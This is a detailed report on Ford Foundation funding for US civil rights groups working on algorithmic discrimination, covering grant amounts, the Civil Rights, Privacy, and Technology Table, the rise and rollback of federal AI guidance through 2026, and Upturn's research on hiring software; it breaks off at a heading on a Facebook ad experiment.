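# Ford Foundation Funding for Civil-Rights Technology Policy Groups in the United States

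## What Ford funds, how much it gives and on what terms

The Ford Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in New York. Since about 2011 it has funded civil rights organizations and technology specialists in the United States to work on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. The software ranges from simple scoring rules to machine learning. Employers use it to choose whom to interview, landlords to screen tenants, lenders to judge borrowers and police departments to decide where to patrol. Ford's grantees study these systems, campaign against some of them and press for rules on others.

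Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Bequests from both men in the 1940s made it one of the largest foundations in the world, and it later sold its stake in the car company. *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026) puts its endowment at $18 billion and its number of grantees at more than 2,300. Ford was interested in civil rights long before it was interested in software. It supported civil rights lawsuits from the late 1960s and helped build public interest law into a field.

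### Why an algorithm can raise a civil rights question

The grantees' work draws on two concepts from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

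Suppose a warehouse company uses software to pick which applicants get an interview. If managers set the software to mark people down because they are Black, that is disparate treatment, and the computer adds nothing new to the case. Now suppose the software never sees anyone's race and simply ranks applicants by how close they live to the warehouse. In a segregated city it might pass 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, though nobody at the company wanted that result. A disparate impact claim would then turn largely on whether the company can justify the distance rule, say by showing that people who live nearby really do stay longer in the job. (If the managers picked the distance rule because they knew it would keep Black applicants out, the case is one of disparate treatment after all.)

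Software makes this kind of unintended harm easier to cause, because a model trained on past decisions can pick up patterns that no one chose. It also makes the harm harder to notice, because rejected applicants seldom learn how they were scored. The Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy* for technology gives examples from other fields: social media companies that enabled discriminatory advertising for housing, employment and credit, and biased algorithms that led to more police in communities of color.

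### The Technology and Society program

That strategy belongs to Technology and Society, the program that has funded most of Ford's technology policy work. The program always covered much more than algorithms. Ford's January 2021 summary sheet, *Technology & Society*, lists "algorithmic bias and high-tech profiling" alongside broadband access, net neutrality, surveillance, privacy, disinformation and competition among technology companies. To get enforceable rules in these areas, the program funded policy research, litigation and public campaigns, and tried to build a profession that Ford calls public interest technology. Its members have technical training and work in government, nonprofits and other organizations that would otherwise leave such questions to lawyers.

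In January 2021, nearly six years ago, the program had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees. The same sheet lists $7 million for international work, $50 million for a public interest technology fund covering 2020 to 2022, and $38 million for 27 grantees under a separate Ford initiative called BUILD. It doesn't show how these sums overlap, so the total can't be found by adding them. By Lake's account, Ford was giving away more than $600 million a year in 2019. The program's budget was a little over 2 percent of that, and work on discrimination by algorithms received part of the program's budget.

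### The terms of the money

A grantee's freedom to spend depends on the kind of grant. Recipients may spend general support on any part of their work, while a project grant pays only for the work it names. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out that a longer grant is not necessarily a more flexible one, since a project grant can run for years and still leave an organization unable to pay its finance staff. Ford also uses "core support" for grants to one program inside a larger organization. The program can spend that money flexibly, but the rest of the organization cannot use it.

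BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks) combined general support with money to strengthen the organization itself, such as its financial systems. The Ford Foundation's *Grants Database* describes five years of flexible funding as the standard offer, though some awards were shorter. Organizations could not apply for BUILD grants, and Ford's program teams instead picked grantees from organizations that Ford already funded, according to Devex (2025).

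Ford pays for Social Bond grants with borrowed money. In June 2020, with the pandemic cutting into nonprofits' revenue, Ford announced that it would sell $1 billion in bonds so that it could give more at once than its ordinary budget allowed. Fortune's *The Ford Foundation announces $180 million in new racial justice grants* (2020) describes one use of the proceeds, which brought Ford's racial justice commitments to $330 million. The remaining label in the database, "Regular", covers ordinary grants, which may provide general support or pay for a single program.

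### Twelve grants

The table below covers the five grantees most relevant to algorithms and civil rights. Upturn is a research group that studies automated systems in hiring, housing and credit. Color of Change is a racial justice organization that campaigns against companies and public bodies, and Ford's grants go to its education fund. Data for Black Lives brings data science to organizing in Black communities. The Leadership Conference Education Fund hosts the Civil Rights, Privacy, and Technology Table ("the Table"), a forum of grantees that Ford set up in 2011. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law runs a Digital Justice Initiative concerned with discriminatory algorithms and data practices. The last column shows whether Ford filed the grant under the topic "Technology".

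| Grantee | Amount | Term | Grant type | Use | "Technology" topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn | $3,050,000 | Jul 2018 – Jun 2022 | BUILD | General | Yes |
| Upturn | $5,500,000 | Sep 2022 – Aug 2027 | BUILD | General | Yes |
| Color of Change Education Fund | $8,250,000 | Dec 2016 – Nov 2021 | BUILD | General | No |
| Color of Change Education Fund | $5,000,000 | May 2021 – Apr 2026 | Social Bond | General | No |
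| Color of Change Education Fund | $2,200,000 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2026 | Regular | General | Yes |
| Data for Black Lives | $250,000 | Jun 2019 – May 2021 | Regular | General | No |
| Data for Black Lives | $250,000 | Jun 2021 – May 2023 | — | General | No |
| Data for Black Lives | $200,000 | Jun 2021 – May 2026 | Social Bond | General | No |
| Leadership Conference Education Fund | $400,000 | May 2019 – Apr 2021 | Regular | The Table | Yes |
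| Leadership Conference Education Fund | $400,000 | May 2021 – Apr 2023 | Regular | The Table | Yes |
| Leadership Conference Education Fund | $400,000 | May 2023 – Apr 2025 | Regular | The Table | Yes |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | $300,000 | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | Regular | Digital Justice Initiative | Yes |

Annual funding differed widely between grantees, which the totals don't show. Ford's records show a 2018 grant to Upturn of $2.3 million, with $750,000 added nine months later, for about $760,000 a year. Upturn's 2022 grant began at $4 million and came to $1.1 million a year after an increase in March 2024. The Table's 2019, 2021 and 2023 grants each came to $200,000 a year, with no increase for inflation.

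Data for Black Lives received even less. Ford's 2019 grant to the group and its 2021 successor were each $250,000, or $125,000 a year. That matches the median of all the grants Ford made in 2023, so the awards to Upturn and Color of Change are the unusual ones. The group's Social Bond grant from Ford spreads $200,000 over five years, or $40,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one employee. The Lawyers' Committee started with $150,000, and Ford's record for the Digital Justice Initiative shows a second $150,000 in March 2024.

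By December 2026, only one of the twelve grants, Upturn's second, was still running. The last of the listed Table grants ended in April 2025, but this is weak evidence that Ford stopped funding the Table, since the database could list a renewal under different wording or another grantee's name.

### How much of this is spending on algorithms?

The twelve grants total $26.2 million, but that is not the amount Ford spent on algorithmic discrimination through these groups.

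Color of Change accounts for $15.45 million of the $26.2 million total, all of it flexible. In its 2017 record, Ford describes the purpose as helping people respond to injustice and demand accountability from government and corporations on racial justice issues, which covers much more than software. In its 2021 and 2024 records, Ford lists the purpose only as "General Support". Of the remaining $10.75 million, $8.55 million went to Upturn and $700,000 to Data for Black Lives, also as general support. Only $1.5 million, the three Table grants and the one to the Digital Justice Initiative, is tied to a named technology project.

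The total is between $1.5 million and $26.2 million, depending on how grants are counted. The high figure is surely an overestimate, and the low figure is surely an underestimate because Upturn's stated purpose is entirely technology policy. Narrowing the range would mean guessing how much of Color of Change's budget goes to technology. If the share were a tenth, about $1.5 million of its funding would count, and if it were three tenths, about $4.6 million would. Both fractions are invented, and the database gives no basis for choosing between them.

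Even the group's own accounts would not fully show what Ford's money supported. A group can spend a flexible grant on rent and accounting, which frees another donor's money for a campaign against facial recognition. Ford's money would then have made the campaign possible without appearing in its budget. This flexibility also limits what Ford can claim, since it did not commission any particular study by giving Upturn a general grant.

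Searching by topic does not solve this problem. Of the twelve grants, the seven filed under "Technology" total $12.25 million. A search for that topic misses the other five, worth $13.95 million, including every grant to Data for Black Lives. Ford filed those under civic participation and civil and human rights. The search also returns grants only loosely connected to the subject. Ford's *General support to promote and protect individual civil and human rights*, a $1 million grant to the Leadership Conference Education Fund in August 2023, is filed under seven topics, including "Technology" and sexual and reproductive health. Program labels help a little. The 2017 Color of Change record lists both Technology and Society and Ford's program on gender, racial and ethnic justice, but it does not divide the money between them.

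The table is also incomplete. It omits the Algorithmic Justice League, which the AI researcher Joy Buolamwini founded to expose harms from AI through research and art. Searching for the League as a grantee would fail too, because it has received its Ford money through other organizations. At least some of these are fiscal sponsors, charities that take in and manage funds for a project. Ford's records list the grantees as YarnLabs in 2020 ($121,330), New Venture Fund in 2021 ($570,000), Code for Science and Society in 2023 ($1.33 million) and Allied Media Projects in 2025 ($710,144). These grants total about $2.7 million, nearly four times what the table shows for Data for Black Lives.

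The Ford Foundation has given three BUILD grants to MediaJustice, which works on media and digital policy. The first, *General support to create media conditions that advance racial justice, economic equity*, was worth $500,000 in 2016. Ford's records list the other two as $3.065 million in 2017 and $3.7 million in 2022. They also list grants of $7.5 million in 2017 and $2 million in 2022 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the civil rights law organization, though neither is filed under "Technology". The Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a research institute, received $300,000 for a technology policy program that Ford's 2021 record describes as including algorithmic fairness. With the $1 million to the Leadership Conference Education Fund, these eleven further grants total about $20.8 million, and the problem of general support applies to most of that money too.

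### Other funders

Ford was rarely the only funder of these groups. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law announced that the Democracy Fund, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, was giving the committee's Digital Justice Initiative more than $1 million, compared with Ford's $300,000. The Democracy Fund also lists general support for Data for Black Lives but doesn't give an amount. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $400,000 in 2023.

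The Leadership Conference Education Fund received large flexible grants from several funders. The Hewlett Foundation's *Leadership Conference Education Fund* page lists $3,221,395 in general support, awarded in July 2023 for 28 months. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Leadership Conference Education Fund* page lists $575,000 in 2023 and $1 million in 2025. Neither page mentions the Table, but Hewlett's money could pay for the managers and offices that the Table relies on, so the Table may cost more to run than the $200,000 a year Ford gives.

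MediaJustice depended much more on Ford. Grantable's *The Center for Media Justice*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $1.2 million in grants to the group for 2024. Ford gave $700,000 of that, or 58 percent, and MacArthur gave the next largest amount, $280,000. The list leaves out gifts from individuals, so Ford's share of the group's total income was probably smaller, though still large for one donor. A change in Ford's strategy would therefore matter more to MediaJustice than to the Lawyers' Committee's technology project.

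### The changes of 2026

That change of strategy is now under way. Ford had already decided to close BUILD. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Ford had spent $1.9 billion of the $2 billion it had committed to the initiative and would honor existing agreements. Former grantees can get help with the transition, which may lead to a new grant from another Ford program or a final "tie-off" grant.

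On October 22, 2026, Heather Gerken, who had become Ford's president less than a year before, announced a plan to reorganize its grantmaking around seven areas. Lake lists them as racial justice, gender equality, inclusive economies, global cooperation, safety and justice, information as a public good, and democratic governance and the rule of law. None has technology in its name, but the subject could still fit under several. The former federal judge J. Michael Luttig (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America’s Call*, quotes Ford's description of the democratic governance area, which includes "civil rights and civil liberties". Policing algorithms might go under safety and justice, and hiring software under inclusive economies. A group like Upturn, which focuses on software across all these fields, does not clearly belong under any single area.

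Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*, reported for the Associated Press that Ford will eventually end some programs, but that officials declined to identify the grantees affected. Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programs, called it "too early to say". Pollard does not name the Technology and Society program. From January 2027, staff will move into three temporary units that manage existing grants while Ford shifts new ones to its new areas. Ford calls this a transition year on its home page. It expects to give about $700 million in 2027, so the uncertainty is more about where the money will go than how much there will be.

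Some funding for AI work now goes through Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose members include the MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes one round of grants meant to shape AI "for the public good", a goal far broader than preventing discrimination. Pooling also makes it harder to credit a grant to any one member, because the members' money is combined before grantees receive it.

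In November the Ford Foundation committed at least half of its annual program grantmaking budget to general support lasting three to five years. From 2028, it will also set aside 5 percent of the program budget for strengthening organizations. If all of the $700 million counted as program grantmaking, the 50 percent minimum would come to $350 million a year. Nonprofit Brief notes that the minimum applies to the budget as a whole, so no single grantee is guaranteed general support, and that Ford gave no start date. More general support will make the database even less informative for tracing money to work on algorithms.

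MediaJustice's current BUILD grant ends in March 2027 and Upturn's in August 2027, when Ford will still be rolling out its new strategies. According to Nonprofit Brief, an evaluation of BUILD that Ford commissioned from the consultancy NIRAS found that some past grantees had trouble maintaining their improvements after the first grant ended, especially without more money from Ford.

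## The coalition Ford convened and the fight over federal AI guidance

The Table grew out of a dispute among Ford's grantees in the 2000s over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The dispute set many long-established civil rights organizations against technology policy groups, media justice groups and younger racial justice organizations. Some of the older groups worried that strict rules would discourage companies from extending broadband to poor neighborhoods. The Ford Foundation's *Lessons from Ford’s efforts to strengthen collaboration in civil rights* recalls that the foundation wanted grantees to look for shared policy wins instead of spending its money fighting each other.

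In *Proud to support net neutrality*, written after federal regulators adopted net neutrality rules in February 2015, the Ford Foundation put its grants to groups defending the policy at about $4 million a year over the previous decade.

### How the Table worked

In 2011 Ford brought together ten grantees: four civil rights organizations, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, and six media and technology groups. The Leadership Conference Education Fund, the research arm of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, ran monthly meetings in Washington. The older civil rights groups at the Table already belonged to the Leadership Conference, a coalition of about 200 organizations.

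According to the Ford Foundation's *Lessons from the Table*, members first worked together on unexpectedly large phone bills and the price of calls from prison, before they took up algorithms. Ford hired a polling firm to test messages on both subjects, and members traveled together to watch focus groups in Atlanta, Chicago and New York. In 2012 they went on a retreat in rural Maine. Consultants later wrote reports on body-worn cameras, payday loans and facial recognition, and helped draft the group's position statements.

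Over time, much of the work moved into working groups. A member would propose a topic, volunteer to lead a group on it and invite others, including outsiders with useful expertise. By 2018–2019 there were 13 groups, covering subjects from pretrial algorithms to census security. Ford puts the membership at more than 30 organizations. Its lists contain 33 names, but three are consultants and one of the original ten had dissolved.

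### The 2014 principles

In February 2014, while the White House was conducting a 90-day review of big data, 14 organizations released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. All 14, or their sister organizations, appear on Ford's lists of Table members. The Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) presented the principles as national civil rights groups' first public statement on the subject. The Media Action Grassroots Network sent the full text to the White House with a letter of its own, MAG-Net (2014), and a sheet of examples. The signers had five demands:

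1. Stop high-tech profiling. They wanted clear limits on surveillance tools and audits of their use. One example was the New York police practice of using license plate readers to record cars visiting certain mosques.
2. Ensure fairness in automated decisions. Systems used in employment, health, education and lending should be judged by their effect on people, with independent review where necessary. A major auto insurer was denying its best rates to people who often drove late at night, which penalized night-shift workers.
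3. Preserve constitutional principles. Police should need warrants and face independent oversight, and government databases should not undermine legal protections. The "no fly" list, for instance, gave people no fair way to challenge their inclusion.
4. Enhance individual control of personal information. People should be able to decide what companies collect and share, and the government should need judicial process to get non-public data. Marketers were selling a list of 4.7 million "Suffering Seniors" with cancer or Alzheimer's disease.
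5. Protect people from inaccurate data. This meant a right to see and correct the records behind important decisions. E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether someone may work, made more errors about legal immigrants and married women than about other legal workers.

The second demand matters most for automated decision-making. It describes disparate impact without using the legal term. MAG-Net did use the term, and argued that any collection of thousands of data points will include close proxies for race, so systems need audits of their effects on different racial groups.

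The White House cited the principles in its report that May and warned that big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit and employment. The citation is some of the best evidence of the Table's influence because it comes from the officials the groups were trying to persuade. Still, it doesn't prove that the principles changed the officials' conclusions.

The Leadership Conference and other groups updated the principles in 2020. Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* lists six, including new headings on transparent and accountable systems and on technology that serves everyone. The 2014 heading on individual control became one on individual rights and the "responsible use" of personal information, which shifts some of the burden of protecting that information from individuals to companies.

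### What Ford's evaluation can show

In 2017 Ford commissioned a report on the Table's first six years. The report's questions covered how the Table had developed, its strengths and difficulties, its value to members and the wider field, and the processes and resources that had made it work. They did not include whether any policy would have turned out differently without the Table.

Most of the benefits Ford reports involve relationships and skills. Tensions eased between groups that had fought over net neutrality. Small organizations gained visibility and access to larger partners, and younger participants gained access to decision makers. Members also valued having a private place to discuss complicated issues.

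The monthly meetings became less productive as substantive work moved into working groups, and some members feared the Table was spread too thin. Grassroots organizations disliked what they saw as an emphasis on legal intricacies and policy analysis. Active membership took staff time and travel money, which was hard on small groups and those based far from Washington. For a time, turnover made it difficult to maintain racial diversity and a balance between policy groups and those representing affected communities.

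These complaints are fairly credible, since Ford had little reason to invent them. Its claims of influence are harder to judge. Ford credits the Table with helping to win broadband subsidies for poor households, a warrant requirement for federal agents' use of cellphone-tracking devices, and changes to advertising at Google and Facebook. But many members already campaigned on such issues. If the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wins a change, both it and the Table can claim the victory, and nobody can observe how the campaign would have gone without the monthly meetings. Members also depended on Ford for money, which gave them a reason to speak well of the project when Ford asked about it.

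Some of the wins did not last. Federal regulators capped the price of prison phone calls in 2015, but an appeals court struck the rule down in June 2017. Congress finally gave the regulators clearer authority in a law signed in January 2023.

### Did Ford steer the groups?

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that funders can use their money to redirect civil rights organizations, which she calls "movement capture". *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) examines the NAACP in the 1920s, when its priority was fighting lynching and mob violence and it was badly short of money. The Garland Fund, a predominantly white foundation, gave the NAACP its largest donation up to then, on the condition that it work on education. Francis coded the subjects of NAACP board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and compared the organization's archives with the fund's. She argues that funders have the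 most power over groups that are new or financially unstable and have few other donors.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes this reading. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst 2020) summarizes his argument that the NAACP's leaders turned the fund's resources toward an agenda they already had.

Ford's history gives the objection some force. Wimpee (2021) found in *Funding a Social Movement* that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. The largest went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, which Ford staff considered moderate. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference got one program grant, and the more radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee got none. By 1970 Ford had settled on litigation and public interest law as its main strategy. About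 four decades later, the Urban League and the NAACP held two of the four civil rights seats at the first Table, and the grassroots groups found the discussions too legal.

Ford replies that it built the Table to allow disagreement. A coalition usually has to take a single position, but Table members could work together on one issue and separately on another. Members, not Ford, proposed the working group topics.

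That is a good answer to the charge that Ford dictated positions, but it leaves out how Ford chose the members. Every member was a Ford grantee, and a monthly policy meeting in Washington suits lawyers better than organizers. The ACLU could have left easily, but leaving would have been riskier for a small media justice group with few other donors. Establishing capture in Francis's sense would require comparing members' agendas before and after 2011, as Francis did with the NAACP's minutes, and Ford's accounts contain no such comparison.

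### What the groups asked of Washington

During the Biden administration, the groups' requests became far more specific than the 2014 principles. In the ACLU's *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy*, a July 2021 letter to the White House science office, 27 organizations, including Upturn, Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee, complained that technology policy lacked the focus on equity the administration had shown elsewhere.

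Eight groups attached a memo on hiring, addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies. They noted that, as of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology. Applicants seldom know enough about the software to complain, so the groups wanted the agency to study the tools itself and to use commissioner charges, which let it open an investigation without a complaint. They also asked for an update to the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests.

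That October, dozens of organizations joined the Leadership Conference (2021) in asking Susan Rice, the president's domestic policy adviser, to make civil rights a priority across AI policy. The ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022) then listed a working group's requests by agency. The group wanted a budget office memo on how agencies buy and use AI, EEOC guidance on race and sex discrimination by hiring software, broader housing guidance on tenant screening, and Justice Department rules against discriminatory technology in federally funded programs.

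The government did much of this over the next two years, and the next administration undid most of it.

| Document | What it contained | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | Five voluntary principles: safe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative | Never binding; the White House dropped it from its website in January 2025 |
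| EEOC guidance on hiring software (May 2023) | How employers could check a tool for disparate impact, with a warning that they could be liable for a vendor's product | The EEOC took it off its website in January 2025 |
| Executive order on AI (October 2023) | Instructions to agencies to write guidance on housing, federal contractors' hiring and the government's own AI | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
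| Budget office memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | A duty on agencies to test AI that affects people's rights, reduce discrimination, notify people and offer appeals, or else stop using it | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 |
| Housing department guidance on tenant screening and online ads (spring 2024) | How the Fair Housing Act applies to screening software and ad targeting | The department withdrew it in September 2025 |
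| Consumer finance bureau circulars (2022 and 2023) | Lenders that use complex algorithms must still give rejected applicants specific reasons | The duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which remains law |

While the White House was working on the executive order in August 2023, Upturn (2023) and its co-signers also asked it to push companies to collect or infer demographic data and routinely test their systems for unequal effects. In the final order, Biden only encouraged financial regulators to require such tests of lenders' models. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies declared that existing law covers automated systems just as it covers other practices, but they created no new duties either.

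Some of what the agencies did closely matches the groups' requests, especially the EEOC and housing guidance. But the administration had ordered a government-wide equity effort on its first day, and the 2022 memo already refers to the forthcoming AI Bill of Rights and to EEOC guidance on disability. The groups were partly pushing agencies to go further with work they had already begun.

The people involved had close ties. Alondra Nelson received the July 2021 letter, led the science office's work on the Blueprint, and in September 2023 became a senior adviser to the Leadership Conference's president. Her appointment came with the launch of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which the Leadership Conference Education Fund described as a hub for research, advocacy and meetings on AI. Axios reported in April 2024 that the Center's advisory council included the heads of the Lawyers' Committee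 and UnidosUS, two organizations that belong to the Table. The launch announcement does not mention Ford, and the Center is separate from the Table, though the same organization hosts both.

### The dispute over disparate impact

On January 21, 2025, Trump also revoked the 1965 order under which the Labor Department audited federal contractors for discrimination. In 2021, the groups had wanted those audits to be stricter. The budget office's new memo still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, but dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce unequal effects on different groups of people.

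On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the rules that supported it in federally funded programs. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules that December. The groups had asked the department for new rules on technology in those programs, but they ended up with fewer protections than before.

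Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers toward the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Black applicants pass the warehouse company's distance rule at half the rate of white applicants, which is below that threshold. An employer worried about liability could raise the ratio by taking race into account, which would be disparate treatment.

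The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took this argument further in June 2026. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent". On the office's reading, the warehouse would need to show only that its distance rule was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Rejected applicants would have to prove that the rule itself caused the gap and that a less harmful rule would work as well.

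The groups addressed their 2021 hiring memo to Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under Biden, among others. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows 2026), she answers that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is simply whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, the law protects qualified workers of every background, and an employer can keep a test that predicts performance.

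The two sides differ mainly over how hard it should be to justify a test. Supporters of the order have a point that a numerical threshold gives employers an incentive to manage the numbers. But a standard based on likely intent works poorly for software. If a model learned from old hiring records to prefer certain postcodes, there may be no one whose intent a court could examine, and the opinion's weak business test would excuse almost any pattern with a plausible connection to the job.

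### What is in force in late 2026

The statutes have not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. An executive order cannot repeal either statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts. The law firm Littler tells employers in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* that disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law.

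Federal protection against biased software is much weaker in practice than the statutes suggest. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they rarely know what the software did, a problem the groups described in 2021. The EEOC, the agency best placed to find out, is pulling back. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported on October 8 that the agency had voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories. Background checks are among the screens that employers automate, although the advice was not about AI.

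The EEOC plans to repeal the 1978 guidelines next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the EEOC projects final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so the guidelines would still apply in December 2026. The EEOC's repeal would not change how other agencies interpret them.

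The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce demographic reports it collects from employers. Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as necessary for disparate-impact analysis, while Chair Lucas cited the Justice Department's opinion. Ending the reports would matter a good deal for algorithms, because comparing pass rates by race requires records of race.

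The groups have meanwhile turned to states and companies. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology lists a June 2025 letter from 60 civil rights groups against a ban on state and local AI laws. By August 2026, advocates were warning that new federal policies could hinder state regulation of discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*). The Center's September 2026 essay collection, *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), is addressed largely to technology companies. Burrows's essay advises employers to test AI tools on their own data and monitor the effects after deployment. Her former agency, which had the power to investigate employers, offered similar advice in 2023.

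### The AI Civil Rights Act

The groups back the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey first introduced in 2024. If enacted, it would be harder to undo than guidance. The bill would prohibit developers and users of algorithms from causing disparate impacts in decisions such as hiring, housing and credit. It would also require notices to the people affected, a public repository of evaluations and a process for appealing an AI's decision, according to MeriTalk. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the oversight provisions, according to GovExec's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025).

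Markey reintroduced the bill on December 2, 2025. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that he appeared at his press conference with Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Lawyers' Committee thanked the sponsors for "their partnership" on the bill, which suggests that the group did more than endorse it.

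Five Democratic senators sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, which was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the official congressional record (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill had gone no further by May 2026, according to the page on the bill at wtfvote.us, a bill tracker. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

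## Upturn's research on hiring, housing and credit algorithms

Upturn is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that tests automated systems and uses the results to argue for changes in law and company policy. Its staff have included technologists and lawyers, and it often works with university researchers. Ford's grants help pay for its work as a whole.

### Hiring

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) surveyed the hiring software that employers were then starting to buy. Rieke and Bogen went to industry conferences, read vendors' marketing and technical documents, and looked at the products' interfaces. They divide hiring into four stages and describe it as a series of small decisions, in which software rarely chooses who is hired but often rejects applicants.

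The first is sourcing, when employers look for potential applicants. Job boards and advertising platforms learn from clicks, so bias can enter before anyone applies. The job site ZipRecruiter let employers give an applicant a thumbs up, then prompted similar jobseekers to apply for the same post. A system like this may show a woman fewer management jobs if her profile resembles those of women who mostly click on junior jobs, even if she always clicks on management jobs herself.

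Screening software then rejects or ranks applicants. A product called Ideal graded résumés from A to D by learning from the employer's past decisions, so an employer that had favored men would probably get a model that favored them too. Other vendors had current staff fill in a personality survey or play computer games, and scored applicants on how closely they resembled the top performers. Any bias in the employer's staff ratings carries over into the applicants' scores. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Scores also make small differences look large, and recruiters may act on a meaningless gap of a point or two.

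At the interview stage, HireVue compared applicants' recorded answers with those of successful employees and gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100. It used word choice, tone of voice and facial expression. Speech recognition can do badly with regional and foreign accents, and facial analysis with darker-skinned women. (HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021, so that part of the example is out of date.)

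The last stage is selection, which includes background checks and the offer. Oracle sold a tool that predicted how likely a candidate was to accept a given salary. If employers have paid women less in the past, such a tool may predict that women will accept less. It could also let employers get around state laws that stop them from considering an applicant's past pay, because they could predict the figure without asking.

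An algorithm can still discriminate when race and sex are left out of its data. *Help Wanted* describes a real case similar to the warehouse company's distance rule. An employer that wanted workers to stay longer found that distance from work was the best predictor of how long they stayed, but distance was also strongly correlated with race. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer can defend a test by showing that it correlates with important parts of the job. Rieke and Bogen argue that this defense is too easy to make when employers use machine learning, which can find a correlation between almost any test and some measure of performance.

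Upturn concludes that bias will arise in hiring tools "by default" unless someone acts to prevent it. This is plausible given how the tools work, but Upturn did not measure any product's effect on real applicants, so it could not determine whether a given tool is worse than the recruiter it replaces. It accepts that human recruiters set a poor standard, and it praises some of the software, such as a Textio product that suggests rewording job descriptions that might put women off.

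For a later Upturn study, *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 large employers of hourly workers in the Washington area between January 2020 and March 2021. They sent each employer one application, under an author's real name and with a generic résumé, and recorded every step of the process.

Five of the 15 employers (Amazon, CVS, Home Depot, Walgreens and Walmart) required applicants to take tests. Some tests resembled the work, such as Walmart's change-counting exercise. But all five also gave personality tests, and many of the questions had no obvious connection to the job. CVS made applicants choose between "It is important to question authority" and a statement about always doing what a manager says. Home Depot asked whether littering in a dirty park would bother them less than littering in a clean one. The researchers feared that such tests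 would screen out people with disabilities and people likely to join a union.

Almost every employer asked when applicants could work, but only two listed the shifts they needed to fill. Applicants with children or a second job therefore had to guess how much availability to offer. Walmart was the only employer to reveal a test result, and it told the applicant that they had failed but not which test.

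One application per employer can't establish discrimination, which would take many applications that differed only in a trait such as the applicant's apparent race. The team also couldn't see how any employer scored the answers. They treated this as a finding in itself and argued that regulators must investigate because outsiders can't. Upturn's *Hiring Technologies* (Duarte, Janardan and Rieke, 2021) presented the research and recommendations to an Illinois task force. In October 2019, Upturn had helped the Urban Institute, a research organization, bring together about 50 employers, software developers, lawyers and scientists to discuss hiring algorithms, according to congressional testimony by Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC.

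### The Facebook ad experiment

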